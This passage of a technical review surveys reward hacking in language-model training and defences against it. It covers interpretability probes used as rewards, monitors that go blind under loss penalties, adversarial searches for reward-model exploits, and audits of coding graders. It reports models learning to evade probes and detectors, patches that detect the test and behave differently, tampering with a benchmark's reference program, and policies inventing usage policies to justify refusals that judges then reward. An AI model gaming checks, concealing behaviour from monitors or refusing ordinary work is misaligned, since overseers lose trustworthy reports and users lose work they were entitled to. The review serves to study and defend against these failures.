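Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction stayed nearly identical after reinforcement learning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. But they checked only models trained without the penalty, so the result doesn't show whether the direction survives when training penalises it, which is the point in dispute.

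### Probes that supply the reward

In the programming experiments, a program can calculate the reward, and the monitor corrects it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to correct false claims in its own long answers. Checking such claims is expensive, so they used probes to provide the reward.

Two probes first find the factual claims in an answer and flag those that are probably false. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes the retraction or correction. Another probe estimates the probability that this resolved the error. The reward is that estimate multiplied by scores for readability and staying on topic, which the original Gemma model assigns by reading the text.

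Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire trained the probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. They estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini. This saving is a strong practical reason to put an interpretability signal in the reward, because many developers could not afford a better grader for every response.

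The complete system, which includes the monitoring probes and a procedure that picks the best of 32 proposed corrections, reduced false claims by 58%. The researchers divide this reduction into three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Inserted corrections make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
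| Corrections deal with the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

Only the first part of the reduction is a change in how the model writes without help. The largest part comes from inserting corrections while the model is still writing, after which it is more careful. Much of this benefit needs no training, because the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitor and inserted corrections. The headline figure therefore overstates the effect of training on the probes.

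The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so the 10-point improvement does not come from saying less. Its benchmark scores were also similar, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, Gemini provided both the labels for the probes and the final measurements, so any error it made consistently would count as an improvement. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

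The reward probes still worked after training. They selected equally good corrections whether they were run on the original model's activations or the trained model's.

### How far freezing explains the success

Prasad and colleagues credit this partly to the frozen model. During training, the reward probes read the original Gemma's activations as it processed the text, so the policy could change its score only through the text, not through its own activations. A probe used in this way is essentially a reward model, and the policy can still over-optimise by exploiting its flaws.

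Freezing only a probe's weights does not give the protection that comes from also freezing the model it reads. Libon and colleagues tested fixed-weight probes that read the activations of the model being trained, and added the probe's score to the loss. The penalty fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests.

Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, compared three ways of adding a probe-based penalty to the reward. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the number puzzle with the forbidden file, using three seeds. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The probe read the policy's activations without a gradient through the score, read them with a gradient, or read the activations of a separate frozen model. All three versions nearly eliminated the cheating, and honest solutions rose to between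 96% and 98%.

The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance, when gradients passed through the score. It stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 with the other two methods, which avoided the gradient, whether or not the reader was frozen.

The frozen reader did seem to help on a chess task the models had not trained on. Models trained with it solved 71% of puzzles honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for those trained with scores from their own activations. But the frozen reader was a larger Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, so its size may explain the difference.

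A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison, though with only one seed. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to avoid harmful answers, using a harmfulness score as the reward. The score came from the activations of either the current policy or a frozen copy of the starting model. Freezing made no visible difference to the results. Both versions reduced harmfulness on the main test from 0.70 to 0.01, and in both, the original probe still ranked a harmful answer above a safe one 84% of the time, compared with 87% before training.

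It also did not protect the quality of the text. In longer runs with the frozen reader, answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well because they contained nothing harmful. Even the best models from shorter runs refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests. This is ordinary over-optimisation of an incomplete reward, and a different reader would not prevent it.

Probes can drift even without a gradient through the probe, as Wong and colleagues saw under ordinary reward penalties. Timing may explain the difference from Fel and colleagues' results. Their penalty stopped the cheating within about ten updates, whereas in Wong and colleagues' runs hacking became common before the probes drifted. A policy that keeps earning rewards from penalised behaviour gains more from anything that lowers the probe's score. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training against a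 deception detector can produce concealment instead of honesty, but that sufficiently strong KL and detector penalties together can prevent this.

A developer can also keep the gradient and update the probe as the model changes. Libon and colleagues updated the probe after every training step, and harmful compliance fell substantially. In a separate experiment, they raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe type. Newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before. Answers stayed coherent after the honesty training, but the models trained against harmfulness often produced garbled text instead of a clear refusal, because the probe's score did not specify what a good answer looks like.

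### Reward shaping and loss penalties over longer runs

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, compared the two routes by training GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems for 720 steps, twice the usual length in this environment, with three seeds for each method. The prompt described three exploits and told the model not to use them, but reinforcement learning without a monitor still produced frequent hacking.

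The researchers prepared their monitors before any hacking appeared. A separate language model wrote honest and dishonest example solutions, and the researchers ran the starting model on them to collect activations. One monitor was a linear probe. Another, called RET, summarised the activation history in a few numbers and learned to predict how those numbers would change from one token to the next.

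With reward shaping, each flagged token lost 4 points, and a response with many flagged tokens lost its reward for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero in all three seeds with both RET and the linear probe, and the models solved more new problems honestly than models trained without a monitor. RET was the better detector, but the trained models did not measurably differ. A third monitor, based on a simple difference between average activations, also flagged ordinary text. Reward in that run fell to zero, and the run stopped after 90 steps.

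Penalties in the loss were much less reliable. The researchers tried four monitors with three seeds each, and hacking eventually returned in 10 of the 12 runs. The RET penalties kept hacking low for roughly the first 300 steps, so a shorter experiment could have made them look successful.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then ran 553 labelled responses through the trained models to test whether the monitors still detected hacks. After reward shaping, the monitors flagged nearly all the hacks. After training with loss penalties, no monitor raised an alarm, even in the two runs where hacking stayed low. One version of RET still ranked hacking tokens above honest ones almost perfectly, so a lower threshold might have made it work again. But a developer who watched only the original alarm could not have told whether hacking had stopped or spread.

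These results favour putting the signal in the reward, although the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of how the signal enters training. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) points out that equal penalty coefficients do not create equal pressure when signals enter training in different ways. Ustaomeroglu and Qu adjusted the loss penalties to have about the same initial effect on the weights as the ordinary training signal, but did not match them to the pressure from reward shaping. They also counted hacks using rules for known exploits, so they could have missed new kinds.

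### Keeping a separate tool for testing

Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, which would help only if the two sets fail independently. The company acknowledges that its most successful tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, which limits their independence. It hopes that more flexible tools, such as activation oracles, will provide a better independent test.

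Wong and colleagues' results with language-model judges suggest caution. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in those runs fell by between 30% and 34% on the same answers. The result may not carry over to interpretability tools, because these judges read text rather than activations, but the same problem of shared errors limits ensembles of reward models.

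A new probe trained afterwards works better. In Fel and colleagues' number puzzle, a new probe reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98 even when training had ruined the original, but it learned from labelled examples of the forbidden behaviour. To rebuild its padding probe, the housing association would need people to read summaries and mark the padding. Those people could also read a fresh sample of the trained model's summaries and check directly for padding.

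## Adversarial searches for exploits in learned reward models

Reviewers can find padding in a trained model's summaries only after training has produced it. An adversarial search looks for such exploits before training, by keeping the reward model fixed and using reinforcement learning to train another language model to write answers that the reward model overrates. A developer can then retrain the reward model on those answers, or use them to train a detector that reduces the reward for similar ones. Like any audit, the search needs a signal other than the reward model's score to distinguish exploits from excellent answers.

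### Searching where two reward models disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model as that signal. Their method, Adv-RM, gives the attacker a reward of

R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ is the score from the second one, both in standard deviations from the average. The attacker gets this reward only if R₁ is above the average for the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Otherwise it gets a large penalty.

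The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so a low R₂ matters much more than a high R₁. With equal weights, the attacker could get a high reward with a good answer that both reward models scored highly but one scored higher. In a test with a gold reward model, 93% of attacks succeeded with the heavier weight and only 16% with equal weights.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and had people judge about 50 pairs of answers for each. The judges agreed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Training a policy for too long against the same reward models produced such pairs only 18% to 24% of the time. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron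 model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to answers without punctuation.

To repair a reward model, the researchers paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary good ones, marked the ordinary answers as preferred, and trained a new reward model on the enlarged dataset. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. But in the test with a gold reward model, their best score was only slightly higher, so the repair mostly delayed over-optimisation. The process took about three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

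### Flaws that the search misses

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM cannot find a flaw that both reward models share. Suppose λ is 10 and the attacker writes two summaries of a residents' meeting. The first is garbled, and the two reward models score it at 1 and −2, so the attacker's reward is 1 + 20 = 21. The second is padded, and both models score it at 1.5, so the attacker's reward is 1.5 − 15 = −13.5. The search therefore moves away from padding, although padding is the flaw that training would exploit.

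The attacker also has to write readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction by using a fixed random table to replace each token the attacker wrote with a different one before the reward model scored the result. GRPO then trained the attacker on the score alone, without a second reward model. The target, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and the attacker's gibberish 43.8. All 800 gibberish responses outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random gibberish averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answer, so the attacker had found specific patterns that the reward model overrates.

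An ordinary training run would probably never find those patterns, because its policy starts from fluent text. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured the effect of how often a policy writes a pattern. They studied language-model judges that compare an answer with the correct one but still accept some worthless responses, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". They defined a pattern's exposure as the expected number of rewarded responses it produces per training step. In a step with 256 responses, a pattern that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that the policy writes only 0.2% of the time has an exposure of 0.5, even though the judge accepts it 95% of the time.

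In all 12 main runs where the policy learned an exploit, the first one it learned had the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them. In the main runs, the policy learned no pattern with an exposure below 1.9, and it learned exploits only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group. When the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, the policy exploited another, and exposure correctly predicted which one in three of four runs.

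These experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that almost never wrote such patterns until Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to do so. The principle is still useful for ranking the results of an adversarial search. The housing association's starting model already pads some of its summaries, so padding has high exposure, while gibberish has almost none. A search could therefore find many successful gibberish attacks and still miss padding, the most likely exploit.

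### Whether a repair works against other attacks

Retraining on one kind of exploit gives uneven protection against others. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited rejected answers step by step until they outscored the preferred ones. They also inserted unrelated sentences into preferred answers to see whether the scores rose. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

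| Reward model trained against | Random edits to letters and words | Plausible word replacements | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Even the combined training barely reduced the success of attacks that replaced words with plausible alternatives, although they needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. The search allowed up to 512 steps, far more deliberate editing than any response gets in ordinary training, so training policies on the repaired reward model is a better test. When Tamber and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a language-model judge preferred the new policy's answers in about 46% of comparisons and those of a policy trained on the original reward model in 40% to 43%. The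 gain was statistically significant but small.

A developer can also repair a reward model without retraining it. *HARVE* (2026) collects pairs in which the reward model prefers a hacked answer to a good one, and estimates the directions in the model's activations associated with this mistake. It then removes those directions from the final scoring layer. Its 1,203 test pairs are harder than most because each hacked answer keeps the length, structure and tone of the good one and adds a single flaw, such as an invented authority.

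### A Hacker and an Auditor

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, by Beigi and colleagues, replaces the second reward model with a detector that learns alongside the attacker. The attacker, called the Hacker, is trained to maximise

R + λ log A − β × KL,

where R is the reward model's score, A is the detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. With λ at 0.5, as in the main experiments, an answer loses only 0.05 points if A is 0.9, but 1.15 points if A is 0.1. The Hacker therefore earns most from answers that the reward model overrates and the detector fails to flag.

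The detector, called the Auditor, is a small network that takes as input the reward model's activations just before the final scoring layer. It combines interpretability with adversarial auditing, because it uses an adversarial search to learn how exploits appear in those activations. Its examples of genuine answers are those that people preferred in the original comparisons. The researchers also checked these answers with a separate measure for each task.

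Examples of exploits are harder to collect because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good. Beigi and colleagues select them with a score made of two parts,

S = (1 − C) × G.

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 4, G is 0.5. C compares two directions in the reward model's activations, one from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. It is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. If G is 0.5, an answer with a C of 0.2 has an S of 0.4 and probably counts as an exploit. An answer with a C of 0.9 has an S of only 0.05, because it seems to improve on the rejected answer in the same way as the preferred one.

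This reasoning could fail for the housing association. If readers usually chose the longer summary, the direction from rejected to preferred would partly represent length. A padded summary would then have a high C, and the filter might wrongly discard it as a genuine improvement. Beigi and colleagues accept that exploits of this kind may need another remedy. But their tests suggest that C contributes little. The final policy's rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) was 36.4% when they selected exploits by the full score, 38.1% when they used G alone, and 49.2% when they chose examples at random.

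The two networks have to improve at a similar pace. After a warm-up period, the Auditor learns only while the Hacker is fooling it on average. It also keeps training on up to 1,000 stored exploits that it missed earlier, so it doesn't forget them when the Hacker changes its approach.

### Reducing the reward for suspected exploits

The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the gated reward

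R × A^γ,

where γ sets how strongly suspicion lowers the reward. Suppose γ is 1. An exploit that scores 4 with A at 0.1 earns 0.4, while an honest answer that scores 2 with A at 0.9 earns 1.8. The reward model alone would have ranked them the other way round. With γ at 2, the rewards are 0.04 and 1.62.

The gate fails when scores are negative, which they often are because only the differences between a typical reward model's scores are meaningful. An exploit that scores −4 with A at 0.1 gets a reward of −0.4, while an honest answer that scores −2 with A at 0.9 gets −1.8. The exploit gets the higher reward, and that reward would be higher still if the Auditor were more certain it was an exploit.

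Even when all scores are positive, adding a constant to them can change which answer wins. An exploit that scores 4 with A at 0.5 beats an honest answer that scores 2 with A at 0.9, by 2.0 to 1.8. If every score rises by 10, the honest answer wins by 10.8 to 7. Beigi and colleagues report scores such as 0.89 and 0.91, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1, where the gate works as intended. They don't discuss negative scores, so a developer who applied the formula to a model such as Skywork would need to rescale that model's scores first.

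### Results on three kinds of reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, excessive length and code gaming. For sycophancy, they measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means writing the expected test outputs into a program or tampering with the tests, and they used GPT-4 to classify which programs did so. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. InFoRM, one of the baselines, trains the reward model to discard information that doesn't help it predict preferences.

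| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code gaming | Programs passing hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary training (PPO) | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InFoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
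| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Full method | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The full method had the least reward hacking and kept almost all the helpfulness gained in ordinary training. Results for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B followed the same pattern, with code gaming at 21.8% and 16.2%.

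Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers achieved 79% of the full method's reduction in sycophancy and 64% of its reduction in code gaming. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from finding the exploits, not from the gate. But InFoRM, which uses no adversarial search, reduced sycophancy nearly as much as retraining did, although its policy was less helpful. Only the gated reward brought sycophancy close to its original level, and even with the gate, code gaming was nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

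The gate can work with an imperfect detector because it only has to make genuine answers receive higher rewards than exploits. Given one genuine answer and one exploit, the Auditor rated the genuine one higher 82% of the time on average. Beigi and colleagues also compared the Auditor with GPT-4 on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all of which the reward model had scored highly. The Auditor gave the genuine answers an average rating of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21, while GPT-4, which read only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34. This is some evidence that activations contain information the text does not make obvious. However, the Auditor had trained on genuine answers from the same pool, an advantage GPT-4 lacked.

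As with any monitor used in the reward, the policy may learn to write exploits that the frozen Auditor misses. The researchers argue that the Auditor has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, so ordinary training should put it under less pressure. The low hacking rates support this for runs of the length they tested. Training a new Hacker against the finished Auditor would test it more directly.

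The researchers also chose the three flaws beforehand and used measurements of each one to set γ, at 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code gaming. A developer facing an unknown flaw would have to guess γ, and too high a value also suppresses good answers. All the policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models might find exploits that the Hacker never tried.

### Whether exploits and defences carry over

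A defence against known flaws would be more useful if it also worked on others. Beigi and colleagues first tested whether training a model on one kind of hacking increases another. The sycophancy rate of a Hacker trained only on code gaming rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, and the code gaming rate of one trained only on sycophancy rose from 4.2% to 28.3%. Both baselines were measured before any reinforcement learning, so part of each increase may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from learning to exploit a reward.

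They then trained the whole defence on one flaw and measured all three.

| Defence trained on | Sycophancy | Length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

The defences against sycophancy and length each worked almost as well against the other flaw as against the one it targeted, but neither helped much with code gaming. The starting rates match those of Llama 2 7B, and on that model an ordinary KL penalty reduced code gaming to 47.9%, slightly lower than with either defence. The final training stage also includes a KL penalty, so the Auditor may have contributed nothing to the small reduction in code gaming.

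The pattern may arise because sycophancy and padding both make an answer more pleasing to a reader, while code gaming exploits a test. An organisation that trains an Auditor on flattery can reasonably hope it will catch some padding, but should not expect it to catch a very different exploit.

### Judges that do not know the right answer

Many developers use a language model as a judge without giving it a correct answer for comparison. Training a policy against such a judge is itself a search for answers that persuade it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of this training on GSM8K, using an exact check hidden from the judge as the true reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them itself, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted.

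After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, about the same as before. The wrong answers had become shorter and cleaner, with mistakes in the arithmetic. Judges not used in training also accepted more of them, with the share rising from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to approve did not solve the problem, because the three judges share many errors. When Zhou trained the policy against all three, the share of wrong answers they unanimously accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen model not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

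The experiment exaggerates the danger for capable models. The required answer format discouraged the policy from reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge could be led to accept. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the policy could reason, its starting accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 percentage points. The outcome also varied between runs. In three of five seeds with a Gemma policy, the acceptance rate rose without any gain in accuracy.

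In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a more elaborate exploit on open-ended requests. They trained small judges to imitate a larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, then trained policies on the small judges' scores. When the small judges gave a score immediately, the policies' scores from the gold judge eventually fell. When the small judges reasoned first, the gold judge's scores rose to a very high level.

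The models learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and declare the refusal appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule against such manipulation to the gold judge's instructions. They found the exploit by reading the outputs, because the gold judge and the benchmark both scored it as an improvement.

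Policies can also find such exploits when nobody is looking for them. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) reports that when a small Qwen3 model was trained with GPT-4o as the grader, its judged accuracy on a set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the right answer. The model had found a style of headings, bullet points and bold text that the judge accepted. Every other model and reward mixture in the project behaved normally.

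Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the policy's. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only an exact match. When used as the training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds, but the policy did not become more accurate.

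The method works only if the judge can solve the task. The Qwen judge solved 93% of these problems on its own, but on programming problems, committing to an answer first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work. The housing association could have its judge list the decisions in the minutes before reading a summary. This would help the judge notice missing or invented decisions, but not padding, since a padded summary would still match the list.

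## Audits of test suites and graders before training

When the grader is a program, auditors can read its code, run it as often as they like and repair it. Suppose the housing association writes a program that checks whether a summary mentions the reference number of every decision in the minutes. A summary that lists only the numbers would pass. An auditor who notices this could change the program to require some text about each decision, then run it on good summaries to make sure they still pass.

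Audits of coding tasks follow the same steps, and language models usually carry out most of them. An attacker writes a solution designed to pass the tests without doing the task, and the grader runs it. If it passes, the auditor has to confirm that it is wrong, because an attempt to cheat sometimes solves the task anyway. The auditor then repairs the tests and reruns valid solutions to check that they still pass. Judging a correct solution to be wrong makes the grader look worse than it is, and a careless rerun can leave the grader rejecting correct work.

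### Patches that pass without fixing the bug

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each task has a description of the bug, tests and the fix the project's developers adopted, called the gold patch. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the description, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and was told not to reproduce the patch.

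At least one of its patches passed on 14 of the 49 tasks, so the first version of the audit, in June 2026, reported a rate of 28.6%. But on three of those 14 tasks, the only passing patches were the gold patch or a trivial rewording of it. Rajan found this by comparing the patches' text, then had another model write short scripts that ran each remaining patch and the gold patch on 6 to 12 inputs. The corrected rate is 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. One exploit checked whether it was running inside the relevant test functions and behaved differently there. Another applied a security setting only to the file names that appeared in the test.

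A stronger attacker found exploits in far more tasks. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the gold patch | Tasks where it differs on a case in the bug description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

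The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that behaves differently from the developers' gold patch in some other situation may be a valid alternative. The last row is the closest to ordinary training, in which the policy never sees the gold patch. In those runs, 28 of the 91 passing patches were the gold patch, so an audit that didn't compare patches with it would have counted many correct solutions as exploits.

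Rajan also attacked R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks built for training. Exploits passed on between 2 and 4 of the 16 usable tasks. The count is uncertain because the passing patches for two tasks may have been correct. The audit had stored only excerpts of those patches, so Rajan could not check them.

Tests like these have also let wrong patches into real training data. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model, was fine-tuned on 5,016 attempts selected because they passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts alongside the gold patch, and 19.4% gave a different result on a case in the bug description. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering, but a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the attempts to be wrong fixes. One checked for the random seeds used in the test and returned answers from a prepared table.

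### Why repairs need their own tests

Rajan then had a language model write new tests to block the exploits. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the gold patch, so they would have rejected a correct solution. A language-model judge was little help in sorting the tests. Running them settled 61 of the cases in which the judge had concluded that a new test blocked an exploit, and the judge was wrong in 30 of those. In one run the judge reported that 7 of 8 tasks had been repaired, but only one repair worked.

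The remedy is to keep a new test only if the gold patch passes it and the exploit fails it. With this rule, a later version of the process produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM training data.

A single reference solution may not be enough to check a grader. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) discovered this by accident in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* while repairing the grader for KernelBench, where a model writes code for graphics processors and earns more reward the faster the code runs. They checked each repair against one reference solution. The repairs blocked a standard way of loading custom code that the reference solution didn't use, so the final grader rejected every valid solution that other models wrote. The researchers had to relax two of the repairs.

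### A loop of attacks and repairs

Zhong and colleagues audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections. They gave each task to three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and told them to look for shortcuts. The models could not see the grader's code. A language-model judge classified 3,632 of the 4,848 passing attempts as exploits. The researchers checked the first 49 tasks with a flagged attempt by hand and found no false alarms. The graders for 323 tasks (16%) accepted an exploit, and the researchers released these tasks as a dataset called Terminal Wrench.

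*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, attributes the same 3,632 attempts to 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). The difference from the earlier count comes entirely from the Terminal-Bench collections, where the number of hackable tasks rises from 85 to 171, probably because the teams differed in how they counted tasks that appear in more than one collection.

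Many tasks had several flaws. One task asked for a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Some attempts replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the right three lines. Others installed empty packages with the right names, or started a dummy process that looked like the display software. Blocking one of these exploits would not prevent the others.

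Zhong and colleagues therefore repeat the attack after each repair. A "hacker" model looks for an exploit, a "fixer" changes the grader to reject it, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly to check that the new grader still accepts a valid solution. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after about ten rounds. The hacker can read the grader's code, which helps it find less obvious flaws. In one KernelBench task, the hacker located the reference program in memory and slowed it down, so the hacker's own code appeared 93,862 times faster. This trick did not appear in any of 49 attempts made without access to the grader's code.

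The loop used Gemini 3 Flash, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then tested the results without seeing the grader's code. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts passed.

| Type of attempt | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack using a publicly known exploit | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attack without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
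| Honest solution | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench was easier to repair because all its tasks share one grader, so a fix for one task protects the rest. But Gemini wrote its attacks only once, and the researchers ran the same attacks against every version of the grader. The zeros therefore don't show whether the grader would withstand an attacker that adapts to the repairs.

On Terminal Bench, the repaired graders rejected more of the honest solutions, even though a solver had checked each repair. For a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that blocked fake results but also rejected solutions that used a slightly different, legitimate method. A few tasks can't be fixed by changing the grader. One requires the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the result in the test environment looks the same as ordinary deletion.

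### Fuzzing a checker

Fuzzing is a simpler kind of audit that needs no language model. It runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find the ones it handles wrongly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to graders by generating answers from rules and running each one through a lenient checker and a stricter one. An answer that only the lenient checker accepts is a candidate exploit. One lenient checker for mathematics took the first number it found as the answer, so if the correct answer was 12, it would accept "I first got 12, but the final answer is 15".

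The lenient checkers accepted 83% of wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56% of wrong programs. Ray planted the bugs in these checkers, so the rates don't measure how common such bugs are. The strict checkers accepted none of the wrong answers, but Ray had designed them to fix those bugs.

For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the rate of wrong acceptances from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. A check for contradictory answers made no difference. For programs, ignoring printed text reduced the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests brought it to zero.

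Ray also tried three existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 answers that the strict rules rejected. All ten contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them counts as a flaw depends on what the task requires. Another, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. This result does not show how it would treat a well-formed wrong call, so an audit should also report how many answers a checker could process.

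Ray searched a fixed pool of answer templates rather than training a language model. The search found an exploit in the lenient mathematics checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, which shows that such flaws are easy to find when the exploits are already in the pool.

### A flaw that appeared only in training

Training can also uncover exploits that no auditor put in the pool. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case from Meta. Gaia2 tests whether an AI agent can carry out tasks in simulated phone apps, such as email and a calendar. Its grader uses a reference solution to check every action that changes something. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent answered, and uses a language model to judge free text.

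When the researchers used an early version of this grader as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex strings of code, which overwhelmed the language-model judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The exploit appeared in search tasks, where the agent's final message is the only action the grader checks. The researchers added a check on message style, and the exploit did not return in later runs.

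Froger and colleagues also measured the grader's accuracy on 450 attempts that people had labelled. The grader agreed with the human labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language-model judge alone. This measurement is useful, but it covers only the kinds of attempt in the sample. A policy may start to write strange strings of code only because a judge rewards them, so a sample collected before training could easily contain no such strings.

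### A preregistered test of leaky rewards

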